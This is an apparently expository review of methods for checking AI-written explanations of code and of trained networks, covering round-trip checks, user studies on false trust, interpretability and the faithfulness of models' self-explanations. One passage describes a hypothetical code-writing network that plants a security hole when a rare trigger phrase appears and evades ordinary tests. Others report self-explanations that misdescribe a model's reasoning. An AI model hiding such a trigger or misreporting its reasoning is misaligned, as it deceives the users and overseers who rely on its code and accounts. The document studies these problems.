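| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
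| The same call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gains 8.2 to 9.8 points over the single call. Nearly half of that comes from the hints, and the advantage over the call with hints is 4.2 to 6.0 points. Letting the judge see the specification as well costs 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge then rejects more specifications that are correct.

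Most of claimcheck's gain comes from raising fewer false alarms on correct specifications, rather than from finding more errors. On Lean, it caught 88.4% of mismatches, while the single call with hints caught 95.9%. A team that most wants to avoid missing mismatches might prefer the single call for Lean.

Hiding the requirement from the first model helps catch errors. When Amster and colleagues let the model see it, the share of mismatches caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. The same precaution should help with explanations of code. A model that has read the requirement "return the average age" may just repeat it when explaining `average_age`. If the model sees only the code, with placeholder names and no comments, it has to describe the sum and the division, and a judge can compare that description with the requirement.

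#### Stronger judges gain less

Amster and colleagues also tried three other judges, but only in the version where the judge sees the specification. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its own single call, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6.2 to 27.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, gained 0.6 to 3.9 points, and its score was within a point of its single call's once that call had the hints.

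Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call without hints. That beats the full claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of the four languages, so switching to a better judge can help more than adding a step. Nobody has published results for a strong judge that sees only the two English texts, the arrangement that worked better for Sonnet.

The results may also depend on the kind of error. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the planted mismatches negate the whole statement, which is easy to notice. *Mathesis*, an earlier comparison that Amster and colleagues cite, used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. The round trip did clearly worse than a direct judge on those statements, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3, an older model.

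Comparing two English texts can also miss an error that neither text mentions. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) formalized a sentence saying that after an element is inserted into a Java list, the value at the chosen position will be that element. One formal version crashed when the element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Translated back into English, it became a statement that the two elements are equal, and the judge gave it a perfect score. The team's tool, Monty, found the fault only because it also ran the formal version on generated inputs.

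### Clover's three-way check

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks a program's code, specification and docstring against one another. In one of its six checks, Dafny proves that the code meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and the method compares the result with the original. The method accepts the program only if it passes all six checks.

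Sun and colleagues wrote 60 small textbook programs with correct specifications and docstrings, and four incorrect versions of each. Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs with one attempt per check, and 52 with up to ten attempts. It rejected all 240 incorrect versions in both cases.

In one group of incorrect versions, the researchers weakened the specification and the docstring together. For `average_age`, both might say only that the result is never greater than the average age. The code meets that specification and the two texts agree, so this is a shared omission, much like the dropped condition in the Texas laws. The table shows how each check did with up to ten attempts:

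| Check | How Clover compares | Correct programs accepted, of 60 | Weakened versions rejected, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification | proof | 60 | 0 |
| Specification to code | five test inputs | 57 | 21 |
| Specification to docstring | GPT-4 reads both | 60 | 4 |
| Docstring to specification | proof | 53 | 30 |
| Docstring to code | five test inputs | 56 | 18 |
| Code to docstring | GPT-4 reads both | 60 | 43 |

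No single check caught all the weakened versions, but each version failed at least one. The most effective check generated a new docstring from the code and compared it with the original. However, GPT-4 compared them leniently, often overlooking information that appeared in only one. Clover rejected correct programs mostly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, another case of the backward model causing the failure. Newer models would probably make fewer such errors.

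Clover works only if each docstring is precise enough to determine one result for every input, and few developers' comments are. It is also unclear how well it would work on programs longer than a textbook exercise. But it did find real errors in work that people had prepared by hand. Sun and colleagues ran it on 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python. It accepted 24, all of them correct, and rejected nine, three of which were also correct. In the other six, the docstring contradicted the specification or the specification was too weak to express what the docstring required.

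## What explanations do for the people who read them

A description can pass a round-trip test and still not help the person who reads it. Readers may misunderstand it, skip it, or trust the code more because it came with an explanation, without checking either. The direct way to test whether an explanation helps is to compare how well people do a task with and without it, but few researchers have done this. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 on AI tools that help people understand code. Only eight measured how well people performed. Most asked people what they thought of the tool or its output, and opinions about an explanation mostly measure how plausible it is.

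What to measure also depends on the reader. Professional developers use explanations to navigate unfamiliar code and review changes. Explanations for students should leave them able to read the next program without help. Someone who can't read code has to decide whether to run a program or rely on its result, and may have only the explanation to judge by.

### Developers in unfamiliar code

In *Ivie*, Yan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured a large benefit from very short explanations. Their tool of the same name works in a code editor alongside GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. When Copilot suggests a single line, Ivie puts a label under each part of it. For example, the label under `figsize=(14, 10)`, a setting in a command that draws charts, is "Width and height of entire figure." For longer suggestions, Ivie puts a summary of each block in the right margin,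 and the programmer can point at a line to see the labels for its parts. The language model GPT-3.5 writes the labels, with instructions to keep each under 15 words and to describe how changing a number would affect the result.

The team tested Ivie on 32 programmers, nearly all of them master's or doctoral students. They had five minutes for each of two image-editing tasks, one with Ivie and one with a chatbot in the editor, and most barely knew the library of commands they had to use. After both tasks, they took a surprise test with 20 yes-or-no questions about the main command in each task. They answered 90.2% correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with the chatbot, while guessing would give about 50%. They also found Ivie less distracting than the chatbot and the work less demanding.

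The chatbot also used GPT-3.5 and usually gave the same information. In recordings of 12 participants, the wording of correct answers matched the chatbot's explanations about as often as Ivie's. But the chatbot's users had to ask for an explanation and then find the relevant sentence in a long reply. So most of Ivie's advantage probably comes from automatically showing short explanations next to the code.

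Because the answers closely resembled the labels, the test partly measured whether people remembered what they had read. Some evidence suggests they could also use it. Four people ended the chatbot task with code that produced an error, but nobody did when using Ivie. People with Ivie also got closer to the target values on two of the four settings they had to adjust.

Short labels don't replace longer explanations. Of the 32 programmers, 22 found it useful to be able to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, and some preferred it for learning the ideas behind a task. A different tool may do less for understanding than Ivie did. GILT, described in a review by Qiao and colleagues, explains whatever code the user highlights. It helped people with their tasks but did not improve their understanding of the code.

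The team checked 100 explanations that Ivie gave for two commands from the study and judged 97% correct. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when an explanation is false, which is the case that matters most to a reviewer.

### Developers reviewing code

A reviewer is looking for mistakes, and people are much worse at finding a mistake than at recognizing something correct. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Some researchers hope that language models will write assertions for reviewers, who could then check one line in place of a whole function. For `average_age`, which adds up the ages over 17 and divides by the number of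 people of any age, an incorrect assertion would be:

```python
assert result == sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

This line demands the true average, so it would raise an error for the ages 10, 20 and 30.

Each participant saw ten functions, each with a description and an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

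The widest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, each listed once. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% were convinced by it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the problem. The incorrect assertion fails only when a shared element occurs more than once in the first list, so a reader who doesn't try such a list has little reason to suspect it.

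Most of the assertions came with a comment, written by a language model, that explained them in plain language. The team sorted these comments into exact, over-specified, under-specified and incorrect ones to see which kinds helped. None of the four kinds made the programmers measurably more accurate than having no comment, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions with an exact comment.

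Under-specified comments, which leave out a condition, were the most harmful. They are hard to catch because nothing in them is false. Programmers who read them were less accurate than those who read exact comments, and more confident than those who read none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people without a comment, but that difference could be due to chance.

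The comments described only the assertions, not the whole functions, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations of code are useless. An accurate comment on the incorrect assertion for `average_age` would be "the result is the average age", which repeats the assertion's mistake. The reader still has to notice that the function does something else. A reviewer has a similar problem with a true explanation of buggy code, because only someone who knows what the code was meant to do can recognize the bug in the description.

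Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. When these programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it failed, but most did so only to confirm a suspicion they already had. The programmers were wrong in 7 of the 12 judgments that relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38. A tool could help by supplying a revealing input, such as a list with a repeated element for the function above, before the reader has formed an opinion.

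### Reviewing code that a model wrote

Developers often have to review code that a language model has just written for them. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well they understand it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and read the task description for a third program without writing it. The team then planted four or five errors in each program and asked the participants to find them:

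| Program | Errors found | Average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. Searching for errors took only half a minute longer than in self-written code, so the chatbot saved a lot of time overall on these small programs. But people also missed more errors, and in real software a missed error can waste much more than ten minutes.

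Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had written with the chatbot. Participants who kept more of the chatbot's code, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

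This experiment tested generated code rather than explanations, but it suggests that explanations would be most useful to the person who prompted for the code, who may know it less well than a reviewer would assume. About half of the participants rated their understanding of the two programs as equal, so asking developers whether they understand the code won't reliably identify those who need help.

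### Students

Beginners find a plain-language description much easier to follow than code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course. In each task, a student read a short description of a function and predicted its results for three inputs. The student then read code that a language model had written for the same purpose and predicted its output. The students got all three predictions right in 59.3% of the tasks when working from the description and 32.5% when working from the code.

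Half of the functions contained mistakes, and the students did much worse on those. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. They may have assumed that the code matched the description, even though the researchers had warned them about bugs. Translators make a similar mistake when they describe a function by its name. An explanation that gives only a program's purpose could therefore make a student less likely to notice what the code really does.

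Some of the functions had comments, which made no detectable difference, though a study this small could miss a modest effect. One of the faulty functions shows why comments may not help. It was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, so "dog" and "cat" should become "god" and "tac". The code reverses the words, sorts them and reverses them again, which gives "dog" and "cat" back. Each step has a true comment, including "reverse the words again" for the last, but the comments leave out that the last step undoes the first.

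All 32 students found the examples of inputs and outputs useful, and 26 found the descriptions generally clear. Students who had grown up without English got 68% of their individual predictions right when working from the descriptions, while the others got 82% to 88% right. Predictions from the code showed no such difference. Examples may therefore be especially helpful in a class with many native languages, because they depend less on the reader's English.

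Classroom studies have mostly measured how students use explanations and what they think of them. In a web development course that Qiao and colleagues describe, students favoured line-by-line explanations. Other students preferred AI-generated explanations to those written by students. In the largest trial that Zi and colleagues mention, a programming class of 700 students had access for a semester to CodeAid, an assistant that can explain code. The researchers studied it through usage logs, surveys and interviews, which can show that students liked the explanations and kept using them, but not that they became able to understand new programs without them.

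In another approach, students write the explanations. Qiao and colleagues describe two studies in which a student explained code, a language model wrote new code from that explanation, and the researchers checked whether the new code matched the original. This method gives the student a concrete result to learn from, such as an input on which the two programs differ, and depends less on a grader's opinion. Because the model may guess details missing from the explanation, a teacher should use functions whose names don't reveal what they do.

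Students can also let a model do the work without learning much about the code. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they completed the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. On questions about the application, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They already knew the application when they used Copilot, which should have raised their scores.

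The students who understood the application best went back to look at code they had written 4.7 times as often as the others. The students who understood less spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8% for the stronger group. This doesn't prove that checking code causes understanding, since better programmers may check more anyway. The students used Copilot mainly to write code, and ten of the 15 reported that it had not helped them understand the application. A tool designed to explain code might have helped more.

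Other experiments suggest that the amount of work a person hands over matters. Oertel and colleagues describe one in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent, which does most of the work itself, remembered less about their own code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot. In teaching, asking students to predict a result before they see the explanation may help, because they have to read the code first.

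### People who do not program

Someone who can't read code can still ask a language model for a program, for example to do a calculation in a spreadsheet. If the model misunderstands the request, the result may look reasonable, and reading the code won't help. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a tool for Microsoft Excel that uses the explanation as a way to correct the program:

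1. The user types a request, and a language model writes Python code for it.
2. The tool runs the code and shows the result in the spreadsheet. It never shows the code.
3. A conventional program turns the code into short numbered steps in plain English, using fixed templates.
4. If a step is wrong, the user edits it, and the tool sends the edited steps to the model as a new request.

One of their examples is a table of astronauts, with each person's hours in space and a list of missions. The user asks for the average mission length. The model's code divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list. The astronaut Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so the correct answer is 1,653.5. The faulty code counts only the Shuttle mission and gives 3,307, which wouldn't look wrong to someone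 who doesn't know the subject.

The mistake is easier to see in the tool's second step, which divides the hours by `count "STS" from column "Missions"`. Commas separate the missions, so the user can change the step to count commas and add one. The user needs to know what missions are and how the table lists them, but doesn't need to know Python.

A person must be able to understand these steps, and the model must be able to turn them back into the same code. The designers used "text" where a programmer would write "string", because the model could process both words but ordinary users wouldn't understand "string". Python counts positions from zero, so the tool adds one to a position before showing it and subtracts one before sending it back. In the team's tests, when nobody had edited the steps, the model's new code gave the same result as the old code about 85% of the time. In the remaining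 cases, a user who changed one step might also have changed something else without meaning to.

The team compared this tool with a version that replaced the steps with general advice, such as breaking a request into parts. Half of the 24 participants used each version. One task was to count how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. For one participant, the model counted the games that New Orleans had hosted. The tool's first step was to select rows where the host city was New Orleans, and the participant changed it to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints.

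Everyone in both groups eventually solved all three tasks. People who saw the steps took about 33 minutes, compared with about 28 for the others, and needed at least as many attempts, though these differences could be due to chance. Judging by how they worked and what they said, people who saw the steps felt more in control and had a better idea of what kind of request would work. Only ten of the 24 participants had limited programming experience, so the study can't show how well the method works for people who have never programmed.

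### When the reader cannot check anything

Editable steps help only if the reader can tell that a step is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly couldn't tell. They used science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, not code. The 125 participants had finished high school but could not solve most of the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned extra money for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, which saw different kinds of explanation:

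| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Showing people an argument for an answer made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Showing them arguments for and against was the most useful overall, because they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But no group judged much more than 60% of the answers correctly, and with only 25 people in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

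Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, because false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation (47%) and lowest among those who saw arguments for and against (41%). Persuasion is a better description of the problem, since a one-sided argument makes both right and wrong answers more convincing.

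People also rated the more persuasive, one-sided argument as helpful more often than arguments on both sides (83% of cases compared with 72%). A company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the worse one.

The argument against a program can be a description of when its result would surprise the user. Someone who wants to use `average_age` at a school needs to know that children in the list make the result too low, but doesn't need to know about loops. If they know who is in the list, they can then decide whether to use the program.

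### Writing explanations that readers can check

These studies suggest a few practical choices, although none tested all of them together. Each claim should appear next to the code it describes, or at least give the line number. Ivie's labels worked well partly because readers didn't have to search a long text for the relevant part. A line number also lets a reviewer check one claim without reading the rest, and a claim without one is reason for suspicion.

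An explanation should include example inputs and outputs, because beginners found them useful and experienced programmers used them to confirm mistakes. As in a round trip, the inputs have to be ones for which a likely misreading would give a different result.

It should also mark which claims someone has checked, and how. Readers in the study by Kaufman and Murali were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so they can't be relied on to notice which claims need more care. An explanation of `average_age` could look like this:

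| Claim | Line | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| It adds up the ages over 17. | 4–5 | Test runs: one person aged 17 gives 0, and one aged 18 gives 18. |
| It divides by the number of people of any age. | 6 | Test run: 10, 20 and 30 give 16.7. Dividing by the adults alone would give 25. |
| An empty list causes an error. | 6 | Test run with an empty list. |
| It was probably meant to return an average age. | 1 | Not checked. This is a guess from the name. |

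The last column should give the actual test, because a tick or the word "verified" would ask the reader to trust the explanation again.

Each reader needs the same information in a different order. A reviewer should see the guess about intent next to the claims about behaviour, since the conflict between them may be a bug. A student could get the inputs first and predict the results before seeing the rest. Line numbers are useless to someone who doesn't program, and an explanation for them should start with the example of 10, 20 and 30 and a warning about children.

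A team can test its format on its own readers by planting a mistake in some of the explanations and counting how many people notice. It should include correct explanations too, because if a format makes people reject everything, they will reject all the wrong explanations as well. Asking readers how confident they are takes a few more seconds and shows whether the format makes them more confident without making them more accurate.

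## Why the same method falls short on a trained network

A language model that explains source code might also be able to explain the program inside another network. A trained network is a complete program that follows fixed instructions to turn an input into a result. Anyone with the weights can read them all, record every intermediate number, change any part and run the same input again. Language models have also become much better at reading code. GPT-5.2's explanations revealed 85% of small edits to short programs, and newer models are stronger.

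Some parts of trained networks look like ordinary programs. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that training works because it searches for simple programs that fit the data. One of his examples comes from a network that recognizes objects in photographs. A unit that responds to dog heads takes input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, much as a function calls smaller functions. Furman calls the argument a hypothesis and admits that such clean results are very rare.

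### The same code with different weights

Here is the source code of a very small network, which takes one age and uses four weights:

```python
def network(age, w):
    hidden = max(0, w[0] * age + w[1])
    return w[2] * hidden + w[3]
```

The second line replaces any negative number with zero, a common step in networks. Two sets of weights turn this code into two different programs:

| Weights | Results for ages 10, 20 and 70 | Exact description |
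|---|---|---|
| 1, −17, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 53 | years past 17, or 0 if there are none |
| −1, 65, 1, 0 | 55, 45, 0 | years left until 65, or 0 if there are none |

A translator that sees only the code can truthfully report a multiplication, an addition and a check for negative numbers, but that description is under-specified because it fits both programs. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) describes a network's code as a rough skeleton and training as the step that compiles the data into a working program. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) similarly compares the weights to a compiled program, the arrangement of layers to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the machine's memory.

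Giving the translator the weights as well solves the problem when there are only four of them. With the first set filled in, the code simplifies to `max(0, age - 17)`, which any current model could explain. With a billion weights, solving it depends on whether the arithmetic simplifies to anything a person could read.

A trained network may have no readable program to recover. A compiled program started as readable source code, but Olah points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes directly from a goal to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a puzzle that asked people to recover the rule by which a network labelled points. One solver argued that this was not feasible, because the network seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby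 ones. "It labels points like their neighbours" may be a true explanation of that network, but a reader can't use it without the list of neighbours.

Furman replies that researchers may be using the wrong tools. He describes a study in which neuroscientists' methods, such as disabling single transistors, failed to explain a chip even though it was running programs, in this case Atari games. This is a fair reason not to give up early, but it doesn't show that any particular network contains a readable program, since someone could say the same about a network that had none.

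A correct description of a network's results may leave out how the network gets them. *Deep learning as program synthesis* discusses networks trained to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113. One network could store a table of answers and another could learn a general method. "Returns the remainder" is true of both if the table is complete. If the table covers only the training examples, the first network will fail on other pairs, so it matters which of the two a network has learned. There may also be no sharp line between them, because someone could gradually change the weights from one network's to the other's without any definite point where the table becomes a method.

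### No names, and no variables to name

Translators rely heavily on the names in code, and a network's weights have none. Ordinary programs can also lose their names when a programmer compiles them for release and removes the table of names. Older translators did badly on such programs. In *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023), summaries of code recovered from compiled programs scored 58.8 on BLEU with the names and 11 without them. BLEU exaggerates the gap, but the descriptions also became vaguer. In *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), a model summarized a function that sets up an image. Without names, it wrote that the function "takes three arguments and performs a series of operations on them." After another model guessed the missing names, the summary mentioned an image.

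Missing names are now a less serious problem for ordinary programs. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI now easily recovers video games' source code, which used to be very slow and difficult work. A familiar structure can also make up for missing names. Le and colleagues found that models described one function as turning a text into a palindrome whether or not its variables had their original names. But replacing the names in solutions to programming contests lowered accuracy at predicting the programs' output from 85% to 71%, even though names should not have mattered for that task.

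The lack of names in a network's weights might even be an advantage, because names can mislead. Shen and colleagues tried special prompts and further training on older models, and neither stopped the models from relying too heavily on names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. Weights contain no names to cause this problem, but a researcher could introduce it by labeling a unit "dog heads" and passing the label to the translator.

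Olah identifies finding the variables as a harder problem than missing names. The line `y = x + 5` means little to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Someone studying a compiled program must first work out which stretches of memory form a variable, and only then what the variable means. The first step is easier in a computer's memory, because most bytes hold a single thing. In a network, one unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, and one pattern can be spread over many units. The 4,000 activations a translator receives from a layer therefore don't show whether the 17th number means one thing, three things or nothing by itself.

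This makes the task longer but not impossible. Researchers can try to separate the activations into features, then describe each feature. The quality of the explanation will depend on how well they separate the activations, a step that an ordinary code translator doesn't need.

### No examples to learn from

Networks that explain code learned from millions of comments written by developers. Nobody has a similar collection of trained networks paired with true descriptions. Many trained networks are public, but their documentation mostly describes what their makers trained them to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

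Researchers could train many small networks on chosen tasks and use each task as the network's description. However, a network may not do its task well. For Eshbaugh's insurance network, "predicts medical costs" is only roughly true and leaves out where the predictions go wrong. Researchers could also set the weights by hand to carry out a known program, which would make the description correct. But a translator trained on such networks might not work on networks trained in the ordinary way.

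We could also have people rate the explanations and train the translator to get high ratings. Paul Christiano, who helped develop this training method for language models, described the difficulty in *"Unsupervised" Translation as an (Intent) Alignment Problem* (2020). Suppose we have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, but no translations and nobody who speaks both. A language model trained on all of it could become fluent in both languages. It might contain everything needed to translate between them, but it is unclear how to train it to translate, because nobody can tell a correct translation from a wrong one.

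Raters who read only English can still judge whether a translation is fluent and sensible. Suppose 90 out of 100 alien sentences mean something the raters would expect, and 10 mean something strange. The raters might approve only 90 of a truthful translator's sentences, but they would approve all 100 from a translator that always writes what they expect. Training would therefore favour the second translator, even though it gets the 10 strange sentences wrong and those are the ones people had the most to learn from.

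Raters can't read a network's weights, just as they can't read the alien language. If the network uses a strange method, they will probably rate a familiar description of it higher than the true one.

A trained network differs from an alien language in that anyone with the weights can run it. Researchers could therefore reward a translator when its text helps someone predict the network's results on new inputs, however odd the text sounds. This would remove much of the incentive to please raters. It would not cover inputs that nobody tries, or distinguish between two methods the network might use to get the same results. To test a claim about the method, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the results change as the text implies.

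### Two hundred words and a billion weights

A short text also can't hold much information compared with a large network. If a writer chooses each word from a vocabulary of 50,000, the most that 200 words can carry is:

```
200 words × log2(50,000) ≈ 200 × 15.6 ≈ 3,100 bits

1,000,000,000 weights × 16 bits = 16,000,000,000 bits
```

A real text of this length carries far fewer than 3,100 bits, because most combinations of words are ungrammatical or meaningless. Even at that maximum, the network has about five million times as many bits as the text. The weights have 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, but there are at most 2^3,100 texts of this length, so most settings must share their description with a vast number of others.

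That would do no harm if all settings with the same description behaved alike, and many do. Furman gives the example of units that never respond to any input, since removing them doesn't change the results. Neel Nanda, another researcher who studies how networks compute, said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that he would expect training to leave in place parts that had been useful only early on, though he knew of no case. Reordering the units doesn't change the results either, as long as their connections move with them.

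Specifying the order of the units in a layer of 4,096 takes about 43,000 bits. Forty such layers would account for 1.7 million bits of redundancy, about 0.01% of the 16 billion bits in the weights. Other kinds of redundancy are probably much larger, but even if three quarters of the bits in every weight made no difference, 4 billion would be left.

A better reply is that a useful text doesn't have to determine every result, and readers bring knowledge of their own. "It names the capital of any country" is only seven words long, but it covers nearly 200 answers because the reader can look them up. If the network gets three capitals wrong, the text only has to add those three. The length needed for an exact description therefore depends mostly on how often the network does something the reader could not have predicted. A guarantee can be even shorter, since it can cover one important property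 and leave out the rest.

An explanation can also be longer than 200 words. Olah points out that compiled operating systems are also very large, and that people have often managed to understand such programs eventually. But he expects a network to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated program, and warns against hoping for a short explanation. A million-word explanation would contain at most about 16 million bits, and few people would read it.

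The part of the objection that remains is that a short description of a large network has to leave things out, and the reader can't see what is missing. Suppose a network that writes code adds a security hole whenever the request contains one rare phrase. The description "It writes working code for the task described" would be true of almost every request, and an ordinary set of tests would support it. If this were an ordinary program, a reviewer could find the line of source code that checks for the phrase, but a network has no single line that contains the check.

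Trying every input won't find the phrase either. With the same vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2^3,100 possible requests of 200 words. Olah explains that programmers can understand a program without trying all its inputs because the code is a far shorter description of its behaviour. The weights are also a finite description, but they can't serve the same purpose until someone can read them.

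### Asking the network to explain itself

A language model already writes English, so we could ask it to describe its own program. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such self-explanations help predict what a model will do:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case that differs in one or two details, such as the patient's age.
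3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation brings:

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it)
       / (1 − accuracy without it)
```

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations therefore contain information about behaviour, although most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question.

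Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family (a series of related models, such as Gemini 3 or Claude 4.5). The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference seems real, but it is small. An outside model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it came from having a sensible account of the answer, which the model that gave the answer did not have to write.

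Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the new case wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations when it had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the same principle would have had the car continue straight.

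These results are averages for simple choices between two answers, and the models had no obvious reason to hide anything. The gain also ranged from 43% on questions about diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas like the one with the car.

A self-explanation can also predict behaviour correctly and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) looked inside four small models for the steps mentioned in the models' explanations. In one example, a model must name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and a good explanation mentions the director, Ingmar Bergman. The team turned the model's activations into text to check whether Bergman appeared in them while the model processed the question.

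When the models answered such questions correctly, the step named in the explanation appeared inside them in only 48% to 69% of cases. In the others, a model may have linked the film directly to Sweden and mentioned the director only when asked to explain. The explanation "Bergman directed it, and he was Swedish" would then be correct about the film but wouldn't describe how the model reached its answer. The method could also have missed a step that was there, so the real share may be higher. Finding the director's name inside a model also doesn't prove that the model used it to answer.

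The researchers used a stronger test on models that sorted news articles and legal texts into categories. They took a concept from the explanation, such as "business", weakened it inside the model, and measured whether the probability of the chosen category changed. For correct answers, between 53% and 96% of the concepts affected the probability, depending on the model and the kind of text. All four models are small and old, and they answered fewer than a quarter of the two-step questions correctly, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

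The two studies can both be right because they test different claims. An explanation may correctly describe how a patient's age influences a diagnosis, and so help predict the model's next answer, but leave out how the model combined age with the other details. Knowing the influence of age may be enough to predict how the model will treat similar patients, but ruling out a hidden rule also requires knowing how the model combined the details.

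### What a model wrote and why it wrote it

Developers often ask a model to explain code that it has just written, and the reply can mix claims about two different programs. Suppose a model writes `average_age` and then makes two statements:

| Statement | Program it describes | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The function leaves children out of the sum." | the function | Run it on the ages 10, 20 and 30. |
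| "I left children out because you asked about staff." | the language model | Remove "staff" from the request and have the model write the function again. |

The first statement is an ordinary explanation of code, and running the function can test it, whoever wrote the function. The second gives the model's reason for writing the code, which running the function can't test. One way to test it is to remove "staff" from the request and have the model write the function again. If the condition on age remains, the stated reason is probably wrong. If the condition disappears, the word probably did influence the code, though the test doesn't show how. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so each request needs several attempts.

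A reviewer deciding whether to accept the function can ignore the second statement. It matters to someone who wants to prevent the same mistake in the next function, because rewording the request will help only if the wording caused the mistake.

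## Translating trained weights into short programs or descriptions

Ordinary training doesn't produce a true description of the network, but researchers can choose a description first and build a network to fit it. For small networks, the description is a short program, and the goal is decompilation, or recovering a readable program from the weights. For large language models, the description is a sentence about what some extra training changed.

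### RASP, a language that works like a transformer

Python is a poor fit for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The loop in `average_age` goes through the ages one at a time until the list ends, but a transformer processes all the positions in its input together, in a fixed number of layers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small language called RASP whose operations match those of a transformer:

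| Operation | What it does | Matching part of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | marks which positions each position should take values from | the attention pattern |
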